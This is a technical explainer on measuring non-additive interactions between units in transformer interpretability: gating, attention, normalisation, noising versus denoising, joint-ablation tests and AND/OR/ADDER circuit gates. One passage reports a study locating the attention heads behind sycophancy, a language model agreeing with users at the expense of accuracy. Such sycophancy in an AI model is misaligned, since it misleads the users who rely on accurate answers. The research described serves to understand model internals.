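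If one early neuron writes only along the gate direction and another writes only along the input direction, then, leaving normalisation aside, their interaction in the gated neuron's activation is exactly the change in the gate multiplied by the change in the other factor. A ReLU neuron well above its threshold just adds its inputs, but a gated neuron still multiplies its two factors when its gate is wide open. Even two early neurons that write along the same direction will interact if the gated neuron reads that direction with both weight vectors. With the gate open, its activation then grows roughly as (a + b)², where a and b are the early neurons' contributions. If each contributes 1 when active and 0 otherwise, the activation is about 1 with one active and 4 with both, which gives an interaction of 4 − 1 − 1 = 2.

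Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, sorted the gated neurons of 12 models by comparing each neuron's two input vectors with its output vector. One of their types, the conditional enrichment neuron, shows why gating is a problem for additive scores. In their example, the gate detects that a verb should come next, while the other input vector and the output vector both represent the word "review". When a verb is expected, the neuron increases the residual stream's "review" component if it is already positive and decreases it if it is negative. An early unit that signals "verb expected" therefore raises the logit of "review" on some prompts and lowers it on others, depending on what other units wrote to the stream.

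Gerstner and Schütze also found many neurons whose two input vectors are nearly orthogonal but seem to represent the same concept, a pattern they call double checking. We expect an early unit that writes only one of the two directions to have little effect through such a neuron. But they classified neurons from the weights alone, so their results show which directions a neuron can combine, not how large the interactions are on real text.

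### Attention

In symbols, an attention head's output at the current token is

$$o = \sum_j p_j v_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_i e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}$$

The query *q*, a vector of length *d*, comes from the stream at the current token. The key $k_j$ and the value $v_j$ come from the stream at token *j*. Softmax produces the weights $p_j$, which are positive and sum to 1. These weights make up the attention pattern.

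An attention head's output is its attention pattern times a value, and the pattern depends on a query times a key. An effect can therefore require three earlier units, one that contributes to the query, one that contributes to the matching key, and one that contributes the information to copy. If we simplify the head to a product of the three, restoring any one or two of them does nothing, and restoring all three gives the full effect. The interaction between any two units is then 0 while the third is ablated and equal to the full effect when the third is restored, so measuring pairs only in the ablated state would show no interaction.

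The attribution graphs in the last section freeze the attention pattern to keep contributions linear, which hides this part of the computation. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph for this prompt had a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it did not show why the model attended to that word.

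To find the reason, Kamath and colleagues use the fact that the attention score, $q \cdot k_j$ before softmax, is linear in the stream at each of the two tokens separately. If each stream is a sum of learned features, the score expands into a sum over pairs:

$$q \cdot k_j = \sum_{m,n} \alpha_m \beta_n \; f_m^\top W_{QK}\, g_n$$

Here $f_m$ and $g_n$ are the feature directions at the current token and at token *j*, α and β are their activations, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. Constant terms, and an error term for what the features don't capture, enter the sum in the same way. The method scores each pair of one query-side feature and one key-side feature, rather than each feature separately.

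In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, large terms involved features for names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues scaled down those features only on the key side, in roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the heads, and the model began to predict generic aunt names. They suspect they had to steer so many heads because later heads compensate when one stops attending. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to steer fewer than half as many.

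Kamath and colleagues also studied a prompt in which the sign of an interaction flips. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". They found one group of heads that attend when a statement fits and another that attend when it doesn't. Pairing banana features with yellow features raised the attention scores of the first group and lowered those of the second, and pairing them with red features did the reverse. A single score for the banana features would have to average over these cases. When the researchers increased a "red" feature and decreased a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

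A later paper, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, presents a method for splitting the same space into a few interpretable components without starting from learned features. In large language models, the method finds components for semantic categories.

None of this accounts for softmax, as Kamath and colleagues acknowledge. Because the attention weights sum to 1, raising one token's score lowers the weight of all the others. Suppose a head attends to three earlier tokens. Two have a value of 1, the right answer, and attention scores of −5. The third has a value of 0 and a score of 0. One early unit raises the first token's score by 7, and another raises the second's by 7. The head's output is 0.01 with neither unit, 0.88 with either one and 0.94 with both. The interaction is −0.81, close to the −1 of a full OR, even though the two units write at different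 tokens and the attention scores contain no product of the two.

Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, derives exactly how a head's output responds to a small change in the normalised stream $u_j$ at an earlier token:

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial u_j} = p_j W_V + p_j\,(v_j - o)\,\frac{(W_K^\top q)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}$$

$W_V$ and $W_K$ are the head's value and key weights. The $W_V$ term is the change in what the head reads from token *j* at its current attention weight. The other term comes from tokens competing for attention. As attention moves towards token *j*, the output shifts from the current average *o* towards $v_j$. Both terms are multiplied by $p_j$, so a small change at a token with $p_j$ near zero has almost no effect, even if a large change there would make the head attend to it. A gradient taken in that state is near zero for the token and doesn't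 reflect the effect of the large change.

### Normalisation and confidence neurons

The model divides the stream by the normaliser *Z* before each attention block, each MLP and the final logits. Every unit that writes to the stream changes *Z* a little and so rescales the contributions of all the other units. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) points out that this makes each component affect almost every later one.

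Some neurons seem to work mainly in this way. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last layer that have unusually large output vectors but hardly change any particular logit. In GPT-2 small, about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions have almost no influence on the logits, and these neurons write almost entirely into those dimensions. Their output makes the stream larger, so the final normalisation divides everything by a larger number and the logits move closer together. The model becomes less confident, but its preferred token usually stays the same. Researchers call these entropy neurons because entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are.

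Suppose one neuron contributes 4 to a logit difference before the final division, the normaliser is 1, and an entropy neuron would raise it to 2. The logit difference is 4 with only the first neuron, 0 with only the entropy neuron, and 2 with both, so the interaction is 2 − (4 + 0) = −2. The entropy neuron's direct logit contribution is 0 because that score is calculated with a fixed normaliser.

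Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism by setting each neuron to its average activation and measuring the change in the model's prediction loss, once with the normaliser free to change and once with it held fixed. The two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They differed a lot for six entropy neurons, and in some cases holding the normaliser fixed removed most of the effect. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several model families, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

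The largest effect came from neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small. When a passage of 100 tokens appeared a second time, the model's predictions of each next token became very confident. Capping this neuron's activation at its average during the first appearance reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to a further 70 per cent, so the neuron normally reduces that confidence. Its activation depends on attention heads several layers earlier, whose effects don't add either. Disabling one head in layer 5 lowered the activation a lot. Disabling either of two other heads alone, in layers 5 and 6, made little difference, but disabling all three lowered the activation further, almost to its level on text that doesn't repeat.

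Baroni and colleagues measured how much error the normaliser causes in direct logit contributions. They compared the contribution of each attention head in GPT-2 small with its true direct effect, which they got by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recomputing the normaliser. The average error was 49 per cent of the average direct effect. They then replaced the normaliser with a constant, one block at a time, while fine-tuning the model to compensate. This made the last step linear, so the error was zero. The entropy neurons were also inactive in the resulting model.

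Removing the normalisers reduced the GPT-2 models' accuracy only slightly, so their rescaling seems to matter much more for attribution than for performance. But rescaling isn't always the main source of nonlinearity. Attribution patching, the gradient estimate of a patch's effect, did not become significantly more accurate in the models without normalisers, so most of its error there must come from other sources, presumably attention and the neurons' activation functions.

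### Four forward passes

All four sources affect even the simplest experiment, patching one unit. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) works out what this experiment measures, starting from the fact that a patched unit in a transformer never carries the whole signal. The stream that enters the unit's layer also continues past it unchanged, and if the unit is an attention head, the other heads in the layer add their outputs to the stream too. The paper calls everything that gets around the unit its bypass. Later layers apply nonlinear functions to the sum of the unit's output and the bypass.

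Let *h* be the unit's output on the clean input and *h′* its output on the corrupted input. Let *r* and *r′* be what the bypass carries in those two runs. If Φ is the output measure as a function of both, there are four possible forward passes:

| Run | Bypass | Unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | clean | Φ(r, h) |
| Noising | clean | corrupted | Φ(r, h′) |
| Denoising | corrupted | clean | Φ(r′, h) |
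| Corrupted | corrupted | corrupted | Φ(r′, h′) |

Denoising measures the unit's effect while the bypass is corrupted, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the pure indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{PIE} = \Phi(r', h) - \Phi(r', h')$$

Noising measures the effect of the same change in the unit while the bypass is clean:

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \Phi(r, h) - \Phi(r, h')$$

NIE stands for natural indirect effect. In both names, "indirect" refers to the input's effect on the output by way of the unit. Subtracting one from the other gives the interaction:

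$$\mathrm{INT} = \mathrm{NIE} - \mathrm{PIE} = \Phi(r,h) - \Phi(r,h') - \Phi(r',h) + \Phi(r',h')$$

INT is the pairwise interaction from the first section, here between the unit and its entire bypass. Noising therefore measures the pure effect plus INT, while denoising measures only the pure effect. All the units share the clean and corrupted runs, so finding INT takes two extra passes per unit on each pair of prompts. Patching several units at once also introduces interactions among them.

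PIE is a unit's effect in a corrupted context and NIE is its effect in a clean one, so they are equal only if the context doesn't change the effect. Algebraically, neither is more correct, although the word "pure" could suggest that denoising gives the correct score and noising adds an error to it. In an AND, for example, the pure effect of each unit is zero even though the behaviour depends on both units. Names also differ between papers. Judea Pearl's original definition of the natural indirect effect matches what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the pure indirect effect.

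Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove what controls the size of INT. Let δ_M = h − h′ be the change in the unit's output, δ_B = r − r′ the change in the bypass, and Ψ the output measure as a function of the stream that the unit writes to. Now move the unit a fraction *s* of the way from corrupted to clean, and the bypass a fraction *t* of the way. The four runs are the corners of this region, where *s* and *t* are each 0 or 1. NIE is the total change along *s* with *t* = 1, and PIE is the same change with *t* = 0. Their difference is the integral of the mixed second derivative over the region:

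$$\mathrm{INT} = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \delta_M^\top\, \nabla^2\Psi\, \delta_B \; ds\, dt = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

The matrix ∇²Ψ, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of Ψ and describes how it curves, and $\bar H$ is its average over the region. It follows that

$$|\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\;\|\delta_B\|\;\max \|\nabla^2\Psi\|$$

So INT can be large only if the unit and the bypass both change a lot between the prompts and the later layers curve strongly in between. The rule for products in the first section is the special case in which the mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere.

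INT is zero if the change of prompt leaves either the unit or the bypass unaffected. It is also zero if the effects of moving the two add throughout the region, as they do when the later layers are linear there. The function need not be smooth, so this covers the ReLU neuron with a threshold of 0, which is linear over the whole range of its inputs.

### How far apart the prompts are

If INT were small, noising and denoising would rank units in the same order. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked this by using exact patching to compute both scores for every attention head, then correlating the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

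| Task | Change from clean to corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | one word switches between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | the two names swap | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-Than | the last two digits of a year become 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | new names, none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | new names, none repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
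| Greater-Than | the last two digits of a year become 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the Greater-Than task, the model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The prompts differ by only two digits, yet the rankings agree poorly. The bound concerns distances between activations, which may not be small even when the prompts are worded similarly.

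On the IOI task with new names, denoising and noising can rank the same head very differently. In GPT-2 small, head 9 in layer 9 copies a name to the output. It has a pure effect of +2.58 on the logit difference and an interaction of −2.28, leaving a noising score of +0.29, so it ranks 1st of 144 heads by denoising and 12th by noising. Head 6 in layer 8 has a pure effect of −0.02 and an interaction of +1.24, so it ranks 133rd by denoising and 1st by noising. A researcher who used only one method would miss or underrate one of these heads.

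Choosing corrupted prompts very close to the clean ones would keep INT small, but it can also hide units that interact. When the two names merely swap, the corrupted prompt still contains a repeated name, so the heads that detect the repetition behave similarly in both runs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that noising with such prompts leaves all four of the known induction heads in this circuit out of its top 26. When the corrupted prompt has new names and no repetition, noising ranks one of those heads 2nd. That head's pure effect is only +0.02, so nearly all of its score is interaction. A close match between the two rankings can therefore mean that the interacting units' activity barely changed between the clean and corrupted prompts.

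The same caution applies to some of the benchmarks for evaluating attribution methods. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know exactly what each part does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues computed INT in 129 compiled programs from one such benchmark collection. In 99 of them, it was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching had any effect.

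This is because Tracr stores each variable of the program in its own set of directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. INT can be nonzero only if an operation combines the patched variable with another that also changed between the inputs, as when it compares two counts. A trained model doesn't separate its variables as cleanly. A method that assumes additivity can therefore do well on compiled programs and still fail on GPT-2, so results on such benchmarks may overstate how well it works on trained models.

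### Interactions between distant layers

INT treats the rest of the network as a single partner. To predict how a neuron in layer 3 interacts with a particular neuron in layer 20, we would have to know how a change in the early neuron travels through the layers in between. Khemais studies this for weight ablation, which edits a component's output weights so that it no longer writes certain directions to the residual stream.

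The simplest way to predict the effect of ablating several components is to subtract what each of them wrote in the clean run. Khemais proves that the error of this prediction splits exactly into one term for each edited layer, plus a remainder that arises only between layers. For two layers, the remainder equals the pairwise interaction between the two edits, which, like INT, is a double integral of a mixed second derivative. The influence only runs forward, because the earlier edit changes what the later component reads.

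The proof doesn't bound the remainder. That would take a limit on how much each layer in between can amplify a change, and Khemais supplies the part of it that concerns attention. From the derivative above, the response of one head to a small change at one earlier token is at most

$$p_j\,\|W_V\| + p_j\,\|v_j - o\|\,\frac{\|W_K\|\,\|q\|}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Khemais checked this limit at 12 places in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a trained language model, and found no violations, but the limit was typically 71 times larger than the measured response. A version that uses only the weights, and so holds for any input, was typically 170,000 times too large. Extending the limit to distant layers means multiplying the limits for the layers in between. If a factor of 71 built up over five layers, the result would be almost two billion times too large. Khemais leaves this extension open, so at present nobody can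 determine the strength of a long-range interaction from the weights in this way.

Measurements suggest that interactions between layers are often larger than those within layers. In five small transformers trained on an artificial task, Khemais ablated sets of components from two or more layers. The median size of the interaction was 0.59 logits between layers and 0.31 within them, but the median total was only 0.30 because the two often partly cancelled. Checking each layer separately would not have shown how far the combined effect was from the sum of the individual effects.

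Khemais also tested five IOI prompt pairs on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, searching in each for a set of up to six components that restore the right answer. Three of the five sets contained both a head and an MLP layer, and for these Khemais set one of each to zero, separately and together. The interaction was 7, 12 and 33 per cent of the summed sizes of the two separate effects. The evidence is limited because it covers one pair of components per prompt pair, one task and only zero ablation. It shows that measurable interactions occur between components in different layers of a model that was not built to have them.

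Khemais looked for a rule that would predict the sign of the interaction from the two components' separate effects on the output and found none. The sign depends on how the change in the early component reaches the late one and how the late one responds to that particular change. Researchers can't work out either from the separate effects, so they have to ablate both components together to find the sign.

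## Testing whether effects add, and reading the sign

To test whether two units' effects add, a researcher has to ablate them together and compare the result with the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone. The answer depends on the output measure and on whether the experiment removes clean activations or restores them. Some recent papers call units redundant on evidence that supports the opposite conclusion.

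### The joint-ablation test

Let Y(T) be the output measure when the researcher ablates the units in T and leaves everything else clean. This is the reverse of v(S), which lists the units that stay clean. For two units, A and B, the test has seven steps:

1. Choose the units, the baseline, the output measure and the prompts before looking at any results.
2. Run the model on each prompt without ablating anything to get Y(∅).
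3. Ablate A alone to get Y(A), then B alone to get Y(B).
4. Ablate both in one run to get Y(AB), letting later layers recompute as usual.
5. Subtract the two separate drops from the joint drop.
6. Average the result over the prompts and compute a confidence interval.
7. Repeat the experiment by denoising, restoring A, then B, then both in runs on the corrupted prompt.

Step 5 gives the joint-ablation difference:

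$$\Delta = [Y(\varnothing)-Y(AB)] - [Y(\varnothing)-Y(A)] - [Y(\varnothing)-Y(B)] = Y(A)+Y(B)-Y(AB)-Y(\varnothing)$$

The interaction is zero if the effects add. Measuring it by both noising and denoising takes eight forward passes per pair of prompts: one clean run, one corrupted run, three noised runs and three denoised runs.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran the ablation half of this test on the early MLP layers of GPT-2 small, using 1,000 prompts from the Greater-Than task. Their output measure was the mean logit of the correct year endings minus the mean logit of the others. They ablated an MLP layer by replacing its output with its average output over prompts in which the year ends in 01. Counting layers from 0, ablating MLP1 alone lowered the measure by 0.374 and ablating MLP2 alone lowered it by 0.517. If the effects added, ablating both would lower it by 0.891. Ablating both lowered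 it by 1.107, so Δ is 0.216.

The 95 per cent confidence interval for this difference is 0.216 ± 0.013. The usual formula is

$$\bar\Delta \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of prompts and *s* is the standard deviation of Δ across them. It is important to calculate Δ separately for each prompt before averaging, because the four runs share a prompt and much of the variation between prompts then cancels.

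The pair's behaviour can vary from prompt to prompt even when the interval is narrow. The ± 0.013 implies that *s* is about 0.21, roughly as large as the mean. If Δ were normally distributed, it would be negative on about 15 per cent of prompts.

With this many prompts, even tiny interactions are statistically clear. In the IOI task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a pair of heads with a difference of only −0.004 whose interval excluded zero. So it helps to report Δ as a share of the summed separate drops. For MLP1 and MLP2, that share is 24 per cent. Researchers who test many pairs also need to allow for false positives. A group of 26 heads has 325 pairs, and if all of them were additive, about 16 would have 95 per cent intervals that exclude zero by chance.

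### The scale of the output

As the first section showed, two units that each add 2 to a logit difference are additive in logits but can interact in probability. With only two tokens competing, the size and even the sign of that interaction depend on the starting point:

| Logit difference with neither unit | Probability with neither | With one | With both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.500 | +0.28 |
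| −2 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 | −0.28 |

The same two units look AND-like when the model initially gives the wrong token a higher probability than the right one, and OR-like when it initially gives them about equal probability. This happens because the curve that converts logits to probabilities is steepest in the middle and flattens towards 0 and 1, so the second unit's effect depends on how far the first has already moved the model along the curve.

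Many circuit studies measure the output by KL divergence, which is how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence from the clean output grows roughly with the square of a small change in logits, so Δ can be nonzero even when the logit effects add exactly. Suppose the clean model considers two tokens equally likely, and ablating either of two units lowers the logit difference by 0.5. The divergence is 0.031 after one ablation and 0.120 after both, almost four times as much, so Δ is positive. KL divergence is also never negative, so opposite effects don't cancel when their divergences are summed. If one ablation raises the logit difference by 0.5 and the other lowers it by 0.5, the divergence is 0.031 after either ablation alone and 0 after both, so Δ is negative.

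Accuracy can also give a different picture from logits, as Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026) show in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*. They edited neurons in six language models further trained for medicine, replacing the size of every number in a neuron's output vector with the vector's average size and keeping the plus and minus signs. This edit, which they call crushing, leaves the neuron in place but removes the differences in size within its output vector. They crushed up to 32 of the highest-ranked neurons together and measured the logit margin between the correct answer and the strongest wrong one on multiple-choice questions.

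In one of the models, AlphaMed-7B, crushing the top eight neurons lowered the margin by 1.40, and crushing the next 24 as well lowered it by only another 1.30. Accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points for the first eight and by another 6.7 points for the next 24. The average loss per neuron was therefore smaller for the next 24 when measured by margin, but larger when measured by accuracy. An answer changes only when its margin falls below zero, so the model can lose much of its margin before it makes mistakes. The two measures were calculated on somewhat different questions, since the margins came only from questions that the unedited model answered correctly.

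Some interactions remain under any strictly increasing change of scale. In a pure AND, restoring one unit alone doesn't change the output, and such a transformation can't make equal outputs unequal. The same holds for a pure OR, and for pairs like XOR, where the direction of one unit's effect depends on the other. A change of scale can remove an interaction only if each unit moves the output in the same direction whether or not the other is restored. Choosing the scale in advance matters most in those cases.

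### Why the sign reverses

In an AND pair, ablating either unit removes the whole effect, so the joint drop is smaller than the sum of the separate drops. In denoising, restoring either unit alone does nothing, so the joint gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains. For an OR pair, the joint drop is larger than the sum of the separate drops, and the joint gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains.

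| Pair | Drop from ablating first, second, both | Joint minus sum | Gain from restoring first, second, both | Joint minus sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1, 1, 2 | 0 | 1, 1, 2 | 0 |
| AND | 1, 1, 1 | −1 | 0, 0, 1 | +1 |
| OR | 0, 0, 1 | +1 | 1, 1, 1 | −1 |
| Serial chain | 1, 1, 1 | −1 | 1, 1, 1 | −1 |

For the sum, AND and OR, both experiments use the same four outputs. Ablation measures changes from the output with both units clean, and denoising measures changes from the output with both corrupted. This difference is enough to reverse the sign, so denoising gives the pairwise interaction I and ablation gives −I.

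The serial chain in the table is the earlier example of a late neuron that copies an early one. Ablating either neuron breaks the chain, so ablation gives the same numbers as an AND. But in a denoising run, restoring the early neuron lets the late one copy the right value, and restoring the late neuron supplies that value directly. Either restoration is enough, so the difference is −1 again. The first section put the chain in the AND row because the researcher there held the late neuron at its baseline while restoring the early one. An ordinary denoising run leaves the late neuron free to respond.

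Running both directions can therefore separate a chain from an AND, which ablation alone can't do. This doesn't always work in a real network, because ablation tests the pair with every other unit clean and denoising tests it with every other unit corrupted. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads use information from earlier heads that detect the repeated name to steer later heads away from it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 36 pairs, each combining an S-inhibition head with one of these earlier heads, and all had negative joint-ablation differences. For the strongest pair, head 5 in layer 5 and head 6 in layer 8, the separate drops were 1.08 and 1.21 and the joint drop was about 1.79. That fits a chain, but restoring either head alone in the corrupted run has almost no effect. The corrupted prompt contains none of the original names, so presumably the later heads have nothing useful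 to copy, and we can't use denoising to determine whether the pair is a chain or an AND.

The table also assumes that both units help. Head 7 in layer 10 works against the right answer in IOI, and ablating it alone raises the logit difference by 1.25. Paired with head 6 in layer 8, an S-inhibition head, it has a joint-ablation difference of +0.63. This value is positive because the harmful head does only half as much harm once the S-inhibition head is gone, not because the two heads stand in for each other, as a positive value normally suggests. Interpreting the sign therefore requires looking at the separate effects too.

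### Smaller joint drops and claims of redundancy

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports a large set of joint ablations in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million individual cells. Kendiukhov chose eight triplets of learned features. Each triplet had one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11, all with the same or related biological labels.

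For each triplet, Kendiukhov ablated every combination of the three features in 200 cells. The outputs were features in layer 17, and the measure of effect was Cohen's *d*, a change in the mean divided by the standard deviation. Cases were then sorted by the ratio

$$R = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A|+|d_B|+|d_C|}$$

In 4,703 of 5,000 cases (94.1 per cent), the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects, and in seven it was larger. The ratio averaged 0.59 for triplets with related labels, compared with 0.74 for pairs in an earlier study. Kendiukhov describes the smaller joint effects as redundancy and concludes that the model has no logical gates that need several of these features at once.

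The sign table suggests the reverse. If any one of three features were enough, ablating one would have no effect and ablating all three would have a large one, so R would be far above 1. If all three were necessary, ablating any one would remove the whole effect and R would be ⅓. The 94.1 per cent is therefore what we would expect from features that depend on one another, and the seven exceptions are better candidates for redundancy. Kendiukhov also notes that ablating a third feature after the other two added almost nothing. This fits an AND or a chain, since in a redundant trio the last ablation would cause the whole effect.

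But these results don't establish that the features form AND gates either. The three features are in different layers, so an early one may act through a later one. In the same paper, the 4,065 features traced from layer 5 had 443,381 significant effects on features in layer 11, which makes such chains plausible. The ratio also discards signs. If one feature raises a target by 1 and another lowers it by 1, the joint effect is 0 and the ratio is 0, although the effects add perfectly. Random error also lowers the ratio, because the denominator sums three absolute values, each of which turns noise into a positive number. A target feature counts as active only if it is among the 32 strongest at its position, so one ablation may switch it off and leave nothing for the others to reduce.

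The same reversal appears in work on language models. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B-it for the attention heads behind sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Ablating heads 9 and 3 in layer 22 together did much more damage than ablating either alone, which they call synergy. In another group of heads, ablating pairs added little damage. They call this redundancy, reasoning that the heads compensate for one another.

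If two heads compensate for each other, ablating either alone should do little and ablating both should do a lot, so the labels would fit better if they were swapped. Comparing the joint damage with the damage from ablating either head alone also isn't enough to show an interaction, because ablating two additive heads with equal effects does twice as much damage as ablating one. The effects are non-additive only if the joint damage differs from the sum of the individual damages. Heads 9 and 3 can be ruled out as a chain, because they are in the same layer and read the residual stream in parallel.

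Joint ablations are hard to interpret without the separate effects. In another of the medical models, AlphaMed-8B, crushing the top neuron lowered the margin by 0.76 and crushing the top 32 together lowered it by 3.20, far less than 32 times as much. This doesn't establish a negative difference, because the lower-ranked neurons are individually weaker and the 32 separate effects could add up to 3.20. Shreyas and colleagues don't claim redundancy from these numbers.

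In MedGemma, one of their models, crushing the top neuron lowered the margin by 0.036, and crushing the top eight lowered it by 0.432. If none of the eight has a larger separate effect than the top one, their separate drops sum to at most 0.288. The joint drop would then exceed the sum, which is tentative evidence of redundancy. However, the ranking came from a different set of questions, so the top neuron may not have had the largest effect on these ones.

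### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Researchers who search for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular behaviour, usually score one connection at a time without testing pairs. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a way to sort connections by type of interaction without testing every combination. They call each connection an edge, which runs from a sender to a receiver, a later component that takes the sender's output as input. In an AND or OR gate, the senders to one receiver combine like the AND and OR pairs above. In an ADDER gate, each sender contributes independently.

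Noising edges one at a time therefore finds every AND edge but misses the OR edges. Denoising does the opposite, and both methods find the ADDER edges.

How much of an OR gate a noising search recovers depends on the algorithm. Greedy search tries removing edges one by one and makes each harmless removal permanent, so it discards OR edges until only one is left. Which edge survives depends on the order of the search. Methods that learn a mask over all the edges also tend to keep just one, and which one they keep depends on the mask's starting values. Gradient estimates score each edge with all the others in place, so they miss the whole gate.

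This makes the circuits unstable. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted how many edges differed between them. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, mask learning produced circuits that differed by about 90 more edges on average with noising alone than with noising and denoising combined. The increase was 22 edges for greedy search and 5 for gradient estimates.

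To separate the gates, Chen and colleagues find one circuit by noising and another by denoising, and compare them:

- Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates.
- Edges found only by denoising belong to OR gates.
- Edges found by both belong to ADDER gates.

The two circuits need about the same number of edges. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will include ADDER edges that the smaller denoising circuit leaves out, and the comparison will misclassify them as AND edges.

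In the previous section's terms, an edge with a high noising score and a low denoising score has a large positive INT. Comparing the two scores therefore amounts to sorting edges by the sign of INT, with a cut-off for small scores. INT measures an edge's interaction with the rest of the network as a whole, so the label "AND" doesn't identify which other edges that edge depends on.

Chen and colleagues checked the labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They removed one or two edges into the same receiver and measured the increase in KL divergence, repeating this 30 times for each receiver. For AND gates, removing two edges had about the same effect as removing one. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one.

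Part of this result follows from how they chose the edges. An edge qualifies as AND because noising it alone has a large effect, and as OR because noising it alone doesn't, so the one-edge results could hardly have come out differently. The two-edge results are better evidence, especially for the AND gates, where removing both edges would have done more damage if their effects added. Removing edges rather than whole components also avoids the problem of chains, since a sender's effect through another sender stays intact. The ADDER result is weaker because two removals can do more damage than one without their effects adding. Even when the effects add exactly, removing both edges can nearly quadruple the KL from removing one.

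The gates also matched other researchers' findings on the IOI circuit. AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. For example, induction heads, which help detect the repeated name here, needed input from both heads that detect duplicate tokens and heads that attend to the previous token. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, and usually connected nearby layers. ADDER gates often included MLP layers and combined early components with late ones. At the output, the three main heads that copy the right name formed an ADDER gate.

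Chen and colleagues measured each gate's contribution as the change in KL divergence when they replaced the whole gate. ADDER gates contributed the most, and AND and OR gates contributed similar, smaller amounts. This suggests that additive effects account for much of these circuits' behaviour. But the sorting method probably exaggerates the gap, because an edge counts as ADDER only if it scores highly in both noising and denoising, which favours edges with large effects.

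The proportions of AND, OR and ADDER edges found in a circuit depend on the search method as well as the model. Greedy search found nearly equal numbers of the three. Gradient estimates found far fewer OR edges, and mask learning found few AND or OR edges. Chen and colleagues explain that mask learning evaluates each edge separately, so an edge in a two-edge AND gate gets only half the credit for the gate's effect and is more likely to be dropped.

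Circuits found by combining noising and denoising were more complete than circuits of the same size found by noising alone, meaning that deleting them from the model did more damage. They were no better at reproducing the model's behaviour on their own, and Chen and colleagues describe their contribution as mainly theoretical.

### From pairs to whole circuits

When a researcher ablates more than two units, the joint-ablation difference combines interactions within every pair, every triplet and every larger group. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the total drop from ablating a set C splits exactly into

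$$Y(\varnothing)-Y(C) = \sum_{M\in C}\mathrm{NIE}(M) + \sum_{T\subseteq C,\;|T|\ge 2}\mathrm{xINT}(T)$$

$$\mathrm{xINT}(T) = -\sum_{R\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|R|}\,Y(R)$$

NIE(M) is the drop from ablating unit M alone, and the cross-interaction xINT(T) is the part of the drop that appears only when all the units in T are ablated together. For a pair, xINT equals Δ. Each NIE also contains the single-unit interaction INT, so scoring every unit by both noising and denoising still leaves the cross-interactions unmeasured, and 26 units have more than 67 million of them.

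Testing every pair can miss an interaction among three units. Suppose the output stays at 1 as long as any of three units is clean. Ablating one or two of them does nothing, so every separate drop and every pair's xINT is 0, and the drop of 1 from ablating all three comes from the triplet's xINT. The sign of a triplet's xINT is also harder to read than that of a pair, because it is +1 for both this three-way OR and a three-way AND. In the AND case, the output is 1 only when all three units are clean, so the separate drops sum to 3, the three pairs contribute −1 each and the triplet contributes +1, giving the correct total of 1.

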